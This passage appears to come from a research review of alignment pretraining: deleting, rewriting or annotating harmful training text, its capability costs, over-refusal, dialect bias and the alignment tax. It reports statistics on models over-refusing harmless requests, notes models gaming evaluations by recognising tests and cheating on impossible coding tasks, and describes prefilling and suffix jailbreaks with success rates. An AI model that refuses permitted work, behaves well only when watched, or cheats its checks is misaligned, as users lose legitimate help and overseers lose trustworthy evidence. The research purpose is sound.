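Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, compared deletion with rewriting in an invented pharmacology of made-up drugs and outcomes. They counted it as harmless to say that a drug causes heart failure, because patients ask about side effects, but harmful to name a drug for someone who wants to cause heart failure. They trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens about this world, then tried to get harmful answers with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

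Filtering out only the harmful statements left a model that still gave the harmful answer 31% of the time, because it could reason backwards from the side effects it had read about. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought this close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. Some of those questions were about dangerous side effects, which a doctor may need to know but this model had never read about. If such questions made up a third of the test, getting them all wrong would lower accuracy by about 24 points, so the missing facts could explain the whole drop.

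Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings didn't solve the problem either. The model trained on the rewritten text gave the harmful answer 43% of the time, more often than the model trained on filtered text, presumably because the warnings still linked each drug to its outcome. The experiment used a tiny world and templated text, so its percentages won't carry over to real models, but it shows that a rewrite can keep the facts without changing what the model will do under attack.

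### Tags for good and bad text

The simplest annotation is a tag. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called conditional training. A scoring program rates each sentence or line of code in a document. Those that score above a threshold get a "good" marker in front, and the rest get a "bad" one. The model then trains on everything with the ordinary loss and learns what kind of text follows each marker. When developers use the model, they put the "good" marker at the start.

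Unlike a filter, a tagger with a stricter threshold throws away no extra text. It only changes some markers from "good" to "bad".

Korbak and colleagues tried to prevent three kinds of output: toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. They compared tagging with ordinary training, filtering, and several methods that change the training objective. To judge capability, they measured how far each model was from GPT-3, a much larger model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

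$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{GPT-3}}}\left[\log p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x) - \log \pi_\theta(x \mid \text{good})\right]$$

Here x is a text that GPT-3 wrote, and π_θ is the probability that the trained model gives it after a "good" marker. The smaller D is, the closer the model comes to predicting GPT-3's text as well as GPT-3 does. Each training method is measured on two things, how often the model produces unwanted text and how far it is from GPT-3. One method is clearly better than another only if it improves one without worsening the other.

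Tagging reduced capability somewhat on this measure. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a longer work that includes these experiments, suggests this is because GPT-3's text contains no markers and so looks unfamiliar to a model trained with them. If so, the measure exaggerates the loss.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report that the tagged models were less toxic than fine-tuned ones, but the tagged models had only around 100 million parameters. Models that small would barely beat guessing on many exam-style benchmarks, so these experiments provide little evidence of how tagging affects the abilities that users of a modern model care about.

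### Rephrasing, refusals and tags together

Maini and colleagues combined four methods in a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM.

Maini and colleagues first had an OpenAI model rate 10,000 examples from the corpus for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5. They then scored the rest with two cheaper classifiers and kept the higher score for each document, which favours recall over precision.

Next they had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase harmful documents in 12 formats, from podcasts to classroom lectures. They told it to preserve the information, explain why the content was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. The abstract gives the size of the result as 100 billion tokens, but elsewhere the paper describes a synthetic dataset of 300 billion.

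One of the paper's examples shows how rewriting can lose facts. The original web page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings of three Black victims in Duluth, Minnesota, and says that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a parent explains the picture to a child. The excerpt printed in the paper keeps the moral lesson but omits the city, the year, the number of victims and the souvenir trade. It also adds people hanging from trees, which the original doesn't mention. The rest of the conversation may restore some of the details, but a small model rewriting billions of words will probably drop and invent facts often.

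The documents that scored 4 or 5 also became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and explains why. Llama then turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics, so that the lesson would also appear outside conversations.

Finally, Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker into harmful text. When SafeLM writes an answer, a search procedure called SafeBeam steers it away from words that the marker would be likely to follow. Looking ahead in this way probably adds computation to every answer. Li and colleagues point out that the markers were inserted at random positions, so a marker can come before the harmful passage it should label. They add that the tagging is much less effective without SafeBeam.

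With these measures, the success rate of attempts to get harmful output fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard benchmarks, though the model became somewhat less helpful because it refused too many harmless requests.

Li and colleagues compared SafeLM with their own baseline model of the same design and size. SafeLM averaged 51.7% on six tests of knowledge and common sense, against 47.6% for the baseline. But Li and colleagues say that SafeLM trained on six times as many tokens, and Minder and colleagues imply about ten times as many. That much extra training should raise the scores and could easily hide a loss caused by the rewriting.

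SafeLM scored 13% on IFEval, compared with 27% for the baseline. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to SafeLM's excessive refusals. The pretraining data is probably not the main cause, because the two models also had different post-training, and SafeLM's base model refused far fewer harmless requests when Minder and colleagues post-trained it themselves.

The safety gain was also smaller against prefilling, a stronger attack. SafeLM complied with 61% of harmful requests, compared with 64% for Li and colleagues' baseline.

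### Reflections in the assistant's voice

Minder and colleagues used Maini and colleagues' classifier to choose which documents to annotate with first-person reflections. They counted documents scoring 3 or more as harmful, and these made up 5.5% of the tokens. They annotated all of these documents, along with an equal amount of harmless text so that the assistant's voice wouldn't appear only near harmful content.

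Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck 975 documents that the classifier had rated most severe. It agreed with the rating on only 2.7% of them and judged 61% to be benign, including safety data sheets and source code. A filter with this error rate would delete useful technical text. When developers annotate instead, a false alarm only adds a comment about values to a harmless document. So a poor classifier does much less harm with annotation than with filtering, at least when its mistakes are false alarms.

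For each document, the team picked a random insertion point and gave the generating model only the text before it. The reflection averaged 53 tokens and followed a special marker that also introduces the assistant's replies after post-training. The model being trained can't use the reflection to predict the words after it, and those words keep the position numbers they would have had without it. The model therefore learns the document almost as if no one had annotated it, so annotation should reduce capability only slightly.

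The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At each size, they trained an ordinary model, a filtered model whose loss excluded the harmful documents, and three models with reflections. One was trained on reflections throughout pretraining, one only in midtraining, and one in both. They tested all the models on 11 standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, and plotted the results.

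All the models, including the filtered one, had broadly similar scores, so these benchmarks give no evidence that keeping the harmful text protects capability. The case for the reflections rests on their effect on behaviour, which was larger in the 3-billion-parameter models.

The exception was a small drop in capability for the models with reflections in midtraining, at 3 billion parameters but not at 1.7 billion. Minder and colleagues suggest that the drop may be random variation, or that the model may have used some of its capacity to represent the assistant's character instead of factual knowledge.

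The larger model's size is a weak objection to the capacity explanation, because that model also trained on about 167 tokens per parameter, compared with 59 for the smaller one, so it had more to fit into each parameter. A stronger objection is that the 3-billion-parameter model with reflections throughout pretraining learned the same character from the same reflections, and the researchers report no drop for it. If representing the character used up capacity, that model should show a drop too.

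The timing of the reflections is another possible cause. Midtraining was the last 10% of the run, about 50 billion tokens, so putting 2.7 billion reflection tokens there raised their share from about 0.5% to at least 5%. The stage also took nearly three times as many steps as the one it replaced. Tice and colleagues' models similarly lost 6 points on MMLU when they got aligned documents late in training. But timing doesn't explain the difference between the two sizes either, because the smaller models had the same concentration of reflections and their steps increased by the same proportion.

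Random variation is still a good candidate explanation for the lower scores. The paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs. However, the two affected models started midtraining from different checkpoints, so chance would have had to lower the scores of both. Repeating only the midtraining stage with several seeds would help settle the question, and each run would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, compared with 6,300 for a full run.

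Writing the reflections with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice the 6,300 needed to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Scoring the documents took about 580 GPU-hours, though the pool scored was more than twice the size of the training corpus.

Minder and colleagues could have used less compute by generating the reflections with gpt-oss-120b instead of Qwen. They estimated that it would take about 10,800 GPU-hours for twice as many documents as they used, which is about 5,400 for the number they used. In a test, their automated judge accepted 90.6% of its reflections, compared with 95.4% of Qwen's. The gap was mainly on harmful documents, where the quality of the reflection matters most.

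The ratio of generation to training compute improves as models grow. Both costs are proportional to the size of the corpus, but training compute is also proportional to the number of parameters, N, so the corpus size cancels out. From the 3-billion-parameter run,

$$\frac{\text{generation compute}}{\text{training compute}} \approx 2.1 \times \frac{3 \text{ billion}}{N}$$

This gives a ratio of 3.6 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, close to the 3.3 that the team's reported GPU-hours imply, and about 0.02 (2%) for a 300-billion-parameter model. The estimate assumes that the same generator could write text good enough to teach a far larger model its values, which no one has tested.

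Minder and colleagues also argue that using more compute is better than losing text. They cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows about fourfold. A developer running short of text has more reason to annotate a harmful page than to discard it.

### A verdict after every passage

Li and colleagues used much shorter annotations but added one to every passage. They split each document into passages of up to 100 words, mostly at sentence boundaries. A small classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, labelled each passage either "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence, and they inserted the label directly after the passage. After an "Unsafe" label they also added the token that ends a document, so that the model would learn to stop writing after labelling its own text unsafe.

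The model has to keep producing these verdicts when people use it, so Li and colleagues inserted them into the fine-tuning conversations too. By a rough estimate, a three-token verdict after every 100 words adds 2–3% to the length of the training text and of each answer, so answers take slightly more computation for as long as the model is in service. Minder and colleagues' models also produce their reflections when answering.

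Li and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the corpus that Rathi and Radford used. They also tried a version in which a 20-billion-parameter model followed each verdict with a short hint about what the next passage should do. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | Average of six general tests | AlpacaEval, win rate | AlpacaEval, helpfulness | IFEval, strict |
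|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.6 | 23.3 | 93.7 | 27.4 |
| Verdicts | 46.8 | 22.3 | 96.0 | 28.1 |
| Verdicts and hints | 48.8 | 22.3 | 92.7 | 28.3 |

The win rate is the share of the tested model's answers that a judging model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, and helpfulness is the share of harmless requests that the tested model didn't refuse.

The verdicts lowered the general average by 0.8 points, which isn't enough to show a real loss. Judging from the usual sizes of the six tests, the standard error of the difference is about as large, even without counting variation between training runs. The AlpacaEval tests used only 300 prompts, so a one-point difference in win rate is three prompts. For the same reasons, the gain from the hints is too small to trust.

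The safety gains were much larger. The next table shows how often models complied with harmful requests under attack, depending on where Li and colleagues had inserted verdicts. In a suffix attack, a program searches for a string of odd-looking text that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. The two suffix-attack columns use different sets of requests.

| Verdicts in | Prefilling attack | Suffix attack, DirectHarm4 | Suffix attack, AdvBench |
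|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Annotating the pretraining data did not help unless the post-training data had verdicts too. Verdicts in post-training alone accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement under prefilling, and they need far less annotation. Also annotating the whole pretraining corpus added the other 10 points, which could still be worthwhile because it cut the remaining successful attacks by more than half.

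Fewer verdicts would cost less but give less protection. In 360-million-parameter models, the compliance rate under prefilling was 21% with a verdict every 100 words, 39% with one every 300 words, and 33% with one every 1,000 words, so it didn't rise steadily as verdicts became less frequent.

Generating the annotations, both verdicts and hints, took about 3,200 GPU-hours per 100 billion tokens. The verdicts alone should take much less, because their classifier is about a thirtieth the size of the model that wrote the hints. Minder and colleagues used about 2,600 GPU-hours per 100 billion tokens, although they annotated only a tenth of their documents.

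### The four methods compared

The table sets out the main costs of each method.

| Method | Model size | Text added or replaced | Preparation | Measured capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad tags (Korbak and colleagues) | About 100 million | A marker before each sentence or line | Scoring every segment | Some, on distance from GPT-3, possibly an artefact |
| Rephrasing, refusals and tags (Maini and colleagues) | 1.7 billion | At least 100 billion synthetic tokens, around a tenth of the mix or more | An 8-billion-parameter model writes the new text | None reported on standard benchmarks |
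| First-person reflections (Minder and colleagues) | 1.7 and 3 billion | 0.55% of tokens, in a tenth of documents | About 13,000 GPU-hours for 500 billion tokens | None clear, except a small drop at 3 billion with late reflections |
| Regular verdicts (Li and colleagues) | 1.7 billion | Roughly 2–3% of tokens | At most 3,200 GPU-hours per 100 billion tokens | 0.8 points, within sampling error |

The number of tokens added is a poor guide to the cost of preparing the data. Maini and colleagues' rephrased text had at least 37 times as many tokens as Minder and colleagues' reflections, but the generator had to process a long set of instructions and the document to write each reflection of a sentence or two. A developer could probably save more by using a smaller generator or annotating fewer documents than by shortening the reflections.

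The capability results are encouraging, but the benchmarks don't test the knowledge that is the main reason for keeping harmful text. They cover school science, common sense and arithmetic, which a safety filter mostly leaves alone. A model trained without pages about lynchings could score just as well on all of them and still know less about American history. To measure what knowledge rewriting preserves, researchers would have to ask models trained on filtered, rewritten and unmodified data about the facts in the flagged documents. Li and colleagues asked such questions in their invented world, where deleting the facts lowered scores by about 20 points.

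## Losses that standard benchmarks do not show

A model trained on filtered or rewritten text can keep its average benchmark score and still get worse at something. Standard benchmarks can't show whether a model has become worse at recognising abuse, refuses more harmless requests, or struggles with some dialects. They can also miss losses in the abilities they do cover.

### Why an average can stay the same

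Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on text rated as safe. For the others, they added the rephrased harmful text and refusals that Maini and colleagues had developed, starting at different points in pretraining. The table gives accuracy in percent on four of the seven benchmarks and the average over all seven.

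| Safety data added | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | TriviaQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 7.4 | 19.7 | 42.6 | 12.7 | 37.2 |
| After 20% of training | 6.1 | 22.9 | 39.8 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| After 60% of training | 5.5 | 21.1 | 41.6 | 5.8 | 35.6 |
| Never | 4.9 | 21.6 | 42.8 | 6.0 | 36.1 |

On two of these benchmarks, the models score close to what a model with no ability would score. If a model that scores 5% on GSM8K lost a third of its mathematical ability, its score would drop by less than 2 points, and its average over seven tests would drop by about 0.2 points. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, all four models scored about as well as guessing.

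Gains on some benchmarks can also cancel losses on others in an average. When the safety data started after 20% of training instead of at the beginning, CommonsenseQA rose by 3.2 points and OpenBookQA fell by 2.8. Both changes may be noise, but an average would hide real changes in the same way. The change on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, is harder to dismiss as noise. The model that saw only safe text answered half as many questions correctly as the model with safety data from the start. Someone who used the model to look up facts would notice that loss, but not the 1.1-point difference in the average.

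The question format can also hide a loss. Minder and colleagues found that their small post-trained models chose the first option about 95% of the time, regardless of its content, even with worked examples in the prompt. Suppose two such models answer only 5% of questions based on content, and one gets 80% of those right and the other 40%. If the correct option comes first a quarter of the time, they score about 28% and 26%, so a 40-point gap in knowledge appears as a 2-point gap in scores.

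Minder and colleagues corrected for this by asking each question four times, with the options rotated so that each one appeared once in every position. They then added up the model's log-probabilities for each option o over the four rotations r:

$$s(o) = \sum_{r=0}^{3} \ell_r(o)$$

Here ℓ_r(o) is the log-probability of the letter that labels option o in rotation r. A preference for the first position adds the same amount to every option's total, so it doesn't change which option ranks highest.

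Tice and colleagues instead gave their models multiple-choice questions to practise on in midtraining. This can hide a loss, because the questions contain facts as well as showing the test format. If a filter removed some school science from the training data, the model could still learn part of it from these questions just before the test.

Later training can also change the format of a model's answers, which makes a loss look larger than it is. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on chemistry teaching material, one model's total probability for the four answer letters fell from 0.60 to 0.14, because it had started to answer in sentences. Its accuracy on their test of constitution following was 40% when it had to give a letter and about 56% when it had to complete a sentence naming the best option.

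### Recognising harmful text

A model that has read little abusive text may be worse at identifying it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this with 1.5-billion-parameter models. They scored web documents with Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater, and removed those above a threshold. Removing more text made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it. Training the models on labelled examples of toxic text before the test didn't make up for what was missing from pretraining.

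General ability also fell somewhat. A toxicity filter that removed 14% of the corpus lowered average scores on question-answering tests by 1.2%, and one that removed 39% lowered them by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues point out that the filtered models were trained on less data. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since a filter for low-quality text removed 27% of the corpus and raised the scores by 1.2%. Toxic documents were longer than average and rated higher in quality, partly because books contain strong language, so a toxicity filter also discards good prose. The model trained without the least toxic 8% of documents was the best at identifying toxic text.

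Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied what happens when developers try to detoxify such models after pretraining. (This is not the team that added verdicts to pretraining text.) They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, using two seeds for each mixture.

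They then reduced the models' toxicity in several ways. One was steering, in which they find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and push the activity away from it while the model writes. The table shows how toxic the models' continuations of a set of prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models' loss on ordinary web text.

| Pretraining data | Treatment | Toxicity | Loss |
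|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| 10% from 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The model trained on clean data lost more capability than the other model when both were treated to reduce toxicity. Bringing its toxicity down to about 20 raised its loss by 0.28, while the other model got below that level with a rise of 0.03. A comparison made before treatment would miss this difference and favor the clean data, because the two models then had almost the same loss and the clean one was less toxic.

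After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on 4chan text was only slightly less toxic than the clean model (37.6 versus 39.3). Strong steering also did more damage to it than to the clean model. The benefit under steering shrank once the share of 4chan text passed about 10%, and the best share for a larger model is unknown.

Li, Chen and colleagues explain the benefit by how a network stores concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

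$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here v_i is the unit-length direction for concept i. If toxicity is highly entangled with something harmless, pushing the model away from toxicity damages the harmless concept too. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, entanglement was highest for a concept that was rare in the training data, and it fell as the researchers added examples of that concept. The evidence from language models is weaker. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity detected toxic text only about one point better, on average, in models trained with 25% 4chan text than in models trained with none.

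When Minder and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from their models, all the models became vulnerable to harmful requests. The models trained on reflections had been the most robust, and they lost the most robustness. Minder and colleagues suggest that stronger alignment may sharpen a model's representation of harmful behaviour and so make it easier for an attacker to find and reverse.

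Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite of what the toxicity studies found. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests as usual. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

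Both findings can be true because the models have to recognise different things. Toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words used in a hostile way, so a model trained on clean text has seen the words but rarely that use of them. Medicine has its own vocabulary, and a model that has never seen it can learn to refuse whenever the words are unfamiliar, which is much easier than detecting hostility. Rathi and Radford propose this explanation, and one of their tests supports it. Their filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

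The difference between filtering tokens and filtering documents probably has the same cause. After token removal, unfamiliar words are a good sign that a question is medical. Document filtering leaves some medical words in the corpus, so unfamiliar words are a less reliable sign. The model trained with loss masking, which could still read medical words, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

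Token filtering makes it easy to teach a model to refuse a whole subject but harder to teach it to refuse part of one. For example, a developer who removed virology from the training data might struggle to train a model to explain how vaccines work but refuse to help make a virus more transmissible.

### Refusing harmless requests

Most capability benchmarks can't detect a model that refuses too much, because they give it no chance to refuse. In a multiple-choice test, researchers usually compare the probabilities of the options without letting the model write an answer. Minder and colleagues also ran several of these tests on their post-trained models without the usual conversation format, because that format puts a model in an assistant mode that can make comparisons unfair. These methods are sensible for measuring knowledge, but a model could refuse every question from a real user and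 still get the same score.

Minder and colleagues measured over-refusal with 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A language model classified each response as an answer, an open refusal or an indirect refusal. SafeLM, a model built by Maini and colleagues, refused 33.2% of the requests, while Minder and colleagues' own models of the same size refused 13.6% to 17.2%.

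Their reported refusal rate weights the two benchmarks equally, so XSTest's 214 prompts together count as much as OR-Bench's 962. At a refusal rate of 15%, this average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of the differences among their own models could be chance, but the gap to SafeLM is far too large to be.

When Minder and colleagues gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training, its refusal rate fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Part of SafeLM's apparent robustness had come from refusing more requests of every kind. Neither attack success rates nor over-refusal rates alone would have shown this.

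Sam and colleagues tested refusals on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Models given safety data from the start of pretraining, or from 20% of the way through, complied slightly more often than the others. With SafeBeam, a search procedure that steers answers away from flagged content, early safety data led to slightly more refusals, though a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful. These results suggest that safety data in pretraining does little harm on ordinary requests. They are weaker evidence about the borderline requests in OR-Bench and XSTest, which models are more likely to refuse.

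### Dialects and minority groups

Filters can also remove more text by or about some groups of people than others. Researchers have known this since at least 2021, when Dodge and colleagues studied the word list used to clean C4, a widely used web corpus. The list removed any document containing even one of its words, most of which were obscene or sexual. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 study as showing that such lists suppress harmless text from queer people and sex educators. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the list also removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language, the dialect many Black Americans speak, and found the dialect still under-represented and misrepresented in open pretraining corpora.

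Stranisci and colleagues ran four toxicity filters, including the C4 word list, over sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 99% of those that mentioned Central Americans, while a classifier trained on online comments flagged 8% and another classifier flagged under 1%. A rate so close to 100% from one filter suggests that a single listed word may be responsible.

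These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't measure how much text about each group a filter would remove from a corpus. A high rate for one filter could partly mean that the other three flagged few sentences about that group. The slur list, for example, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to review 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged, which suggests that the filters are far too aggressive. The true share of needless removals is probably lower, though, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, which are harder cases than usual.

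*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that removing text by or about minority groups can limit a model's ability to understand or write their dialects. The study did not involve training a model on the filtered text, so this effect is an inference. The argument is plausible, but an average score would be a poor way to check it. If a dialect made up 1% of a test set and the model's loss on it rose by 10%, the average loss would rise by only about 0.1%.

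The filters in these audits target toxicity or low quality, not dangerous knowledge or discussion of AI, so the filters used for alignment pretraining may not have the same bias. A word list for biological threats is unlikely to flag text because of its dialect, but it might remove local accounts of epidemics, which would reduce what a model knows about the places where they happened.

### Evaluation awareness and monitorability

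OpenAI tested its midtrained models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on programming contest problems, and found no significant difference in capability. Its researchers named two possible side effects that they had not measured. Documents about aligned or misaligned AI could make a model better at recognising when it is being tested (evaluation awareness). These documents could also make misbehaviour harder to detect from the model's actions and written reasoning (reduced monitorability).

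Evaluation awareness would undermine the evidence that the intervention worked, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test gets a better alignment score without being safer in use. The training documents could plausibly teach a model to recognise tests. One is a mock news feature about a controlled study in which an AI monitor has to decide whether to report a security flaw. A model trained on thousands of such documents may recognise a similar scenario as an experiment.

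OpenAI's chat tests offer a weak hint that this training may make models better at recognizing tests. Documents about misaligned AI raised alignment scores about as much as documents about aligned AI did, so the behavior the documents depict can't explain the improvement. Better recognition of tests would explain it, but so would OpenAI's own suggestion that either kind of document makes alignment a more prominent subject for the model. In more realistic tests, where the models acted as agents, neither kind of document made a significant difference on average.

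There is even less evidence on monitorability. A model trained on many accounts of AIs hiding their intentions might learn what monitors look for. But documents in which an AI openly considers a misaligned option before rejecting it could teach a model to write out such options when it considers them, which would help a monitor. Only a direct test could show which effect is stronger.

### A test set that would catch these losses

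The table lists tests that could be run alongside the standard benchmarks.

| Possible loss | Test | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ability near the floor | Loss on held-out text, and benchmarks on which the unmodified model does much better than guessing | A separate result for every benchmark |
| Knowledge hidden by format | Each question in every option order, and again as a sentence to complete | No practice questions on the tested subject |
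| Recognising harm | Detecting toxic text after fine-tuning, and refusing part of a subject | Human-labelled examples of harmful and harmless text on the same subject |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary ones | Identical post-training, and attack success rates for the same models |
| Dialects and groups | Share of each group's text that the filter removes, and loss on what remains | Matched samples of text, including text no filter flagged |
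| Evaluation awareness | The same temptation in an obvious test and in a realistic setting | Realistic conversations |
| Monitorability | Share of known misbehaviour that a monitor catches | Cases in which the model certainly misbehaved |

The test for dialects can start before any training, because it only needs the filter. *Data Caricatures* took web text that a classifier rated as at least 80% likely to be African American English, sampled the same amount of text rated as White-aligned English, and compared the scores that 16 filters gave to each. A developer could do the same with a new filter for a small fraction of the cost of a training run, and change the threshold if it removed much more of one dialect's text than the other's.

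A test for harm recognition should compare models at equal capability. Li, Chen and colleagues' results show that a stronger treatment can make almost any model less toxic while damaging its capability. Researchers could plot each model's toxicity against its loss at several strengths of the same treatment and compare the curves.

About 1,100 prompts per model are enough to detect a 3-point difference in over-refusal when the refusal rate is around 15% and the two models' errors are independent. OR-Bench and XSTest together have 1,176 prompts. Counting all of them equally, instead of averaging the two benchmarks' scores, would lower the smallest detectable difference from nearly 4 points to about 3.

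Studying evaluation awareness and monitorability requires more capable models than most experiments on pretraining data have used. Minder and colleagues had to infer their models' preferences from the probabilities of fixed answers, because models of that size often hedged or refused when they could write freely. If a model can't explain a choice in its own words, a monitor has no explanation to read.

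A monitorability test also needs a reliable way to know when a model has misbehaved. OpenAI's impossible coding tasks provide one, because no legitimate program can pass their automatic checks. Any model whose program passes must have cheated. Researchers could give a monitor the reasoning from passing attempts and compare how often it detects the cheating for a model midtrained on documents about AI and for a data-matched baseline.

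## Whether safety data can improve capability

If safety data made a model more capable, the alignment tax would be negative, and developers would have a commercial reason to use the data. A few experiments report small capability gains. Whether these amount to a negative tax depends on which model is used for comparison, and on whether the safety content caused the gain or something else that changed with it did.

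### The argument for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum essay from the company AE Studio, makes the fullest argument that alignment techniques can improve capability. It assumes that companies will keep building more capable AI whatever safety researchers prefer. LessWrong's entry on the alignment tax gives a tax of zero as the best case. The essay proposes a better one, a technique that removes the danger and improves capability so clearly that no competitor can do without it.

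AE Studio had also surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. One commenter pointed out that both statements are so extreme that few people would agree with them. The survey shows that most of these researchers see some overlap between the goals, but it is not evidence that any particular method has a negative alignment tax.

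The essay's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. GPT-4 was more useful and better behaved than its base model, and every leading company adopted the technique. Another example is rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. The essay credits this method for gains in safety and ability in OpenAI's o1 models. A commenter replied that OpenAI's public documents don't show whether o1 was trained this way.

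The essay's most speculative proposal is to build concern for others into a system's architecture. One commenter objected that an agent serving someone else's goals must be worse at achieving its own. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, answered that other agents' interests should be part of an agent's own goals, and that many social skills may depend on this. No experiment in the essay tests the idea.

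AE Studio's later essay, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, lists further evidence, including a form of RLHF that pursues helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together, and averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF. Both are post-training methods. Averaging is also weak evidence for a negative tax, because it is meant to limit the capability lost to RLHF.

The suggestion closest to alignment pretraining came from a commenter, who thought that large synthetic datasets showing good human values, or powerful AIs obeying people, might have a negative alignment tax, or at least a much smaller one than usual. Companies already want to learn how to train on synthetic data, so they would need less persuading to use these datasets.

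### Safety gains and borrowed gains

Several commenters objected that the essay credits safety with gains that come from elsewhere. RLHF teaches a model to answer questions, which makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous, and to refuse some requests, which makes it safer and slightly less useful. Comparing GPT-4 with its base model measures the two effects together. One commenter expected that a company rewarding only helpfulness would lose no capability and might gain some, since users often complain about refusals.

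The same commenter gave the example of an agent that works through the consequences of an action before taking it. This planning should improve the agent's performance, but checking the ethical consequences as well takes slightly longer than checking only whether the action will work.

The objection can be written as a sum. Let S₀ be the score of an ordinary model, S_c its score with only the general improvement, and S_cs its score with the safety content as well:

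$$\underbrace{S_0 - S_{cs}}_{\text{measured tax}} = (S_0 - S_c) + \underbrace{(S_c - S_{cs})}_{\text{tax on the safety content}}$$

If the general improvement adds 5 points and the safety content subtracts 2, the measured tax is −3 points, but a competitor that adopts only the general improvement will be 2 points ahead. The safety content then has no commercial advantage, even though the package as a whole improves capability.

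In reply, the AE Studio team distinguished techniques that people can use for either safety or capability from techniques that inherently advance both. The distinction is sensible, but researchers need to measure S_c to tell which kind they have. Another commenter set a stricter standard, under which a safety measure that raises capability still has a positive tax if the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere.

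A negative tax would also not guarantee that AI will be safe, because alignment research could make AI more useful on average while dangerous AI remained easier to build than safe AI. The AE Studio team accepted this point, and the essay warns against presenting capability work as safety work.

### The timing experiment

The strongest pretraining evidence that safety data can improve capability comes from Sam and colleagues, who studied when in pretraining to introduce Maini and colleagues' safety data. They trained four models, which received this data (rephrased text, refusals and warning tags) from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The model that never received it was trained only on text rated as safe.

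The best time to introduce safety data depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that switched to it after 20% or 60% of pretraining complied with the fewest harmful requests, both as base models and after instruction training. The base model trained only on safe text complied with the most. With SafeBeam, which steers answers away from flagged content, introducing safety data at the start worked best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language in general before it can learn safety deeply, while SafeBeam needs a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which takes longer to form. They did not test either explanation.

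The models ranked in a different order on capability, and the model that had safety data from the start had the highest average. The table shows each model's difference from the safe-only model in percentage points.

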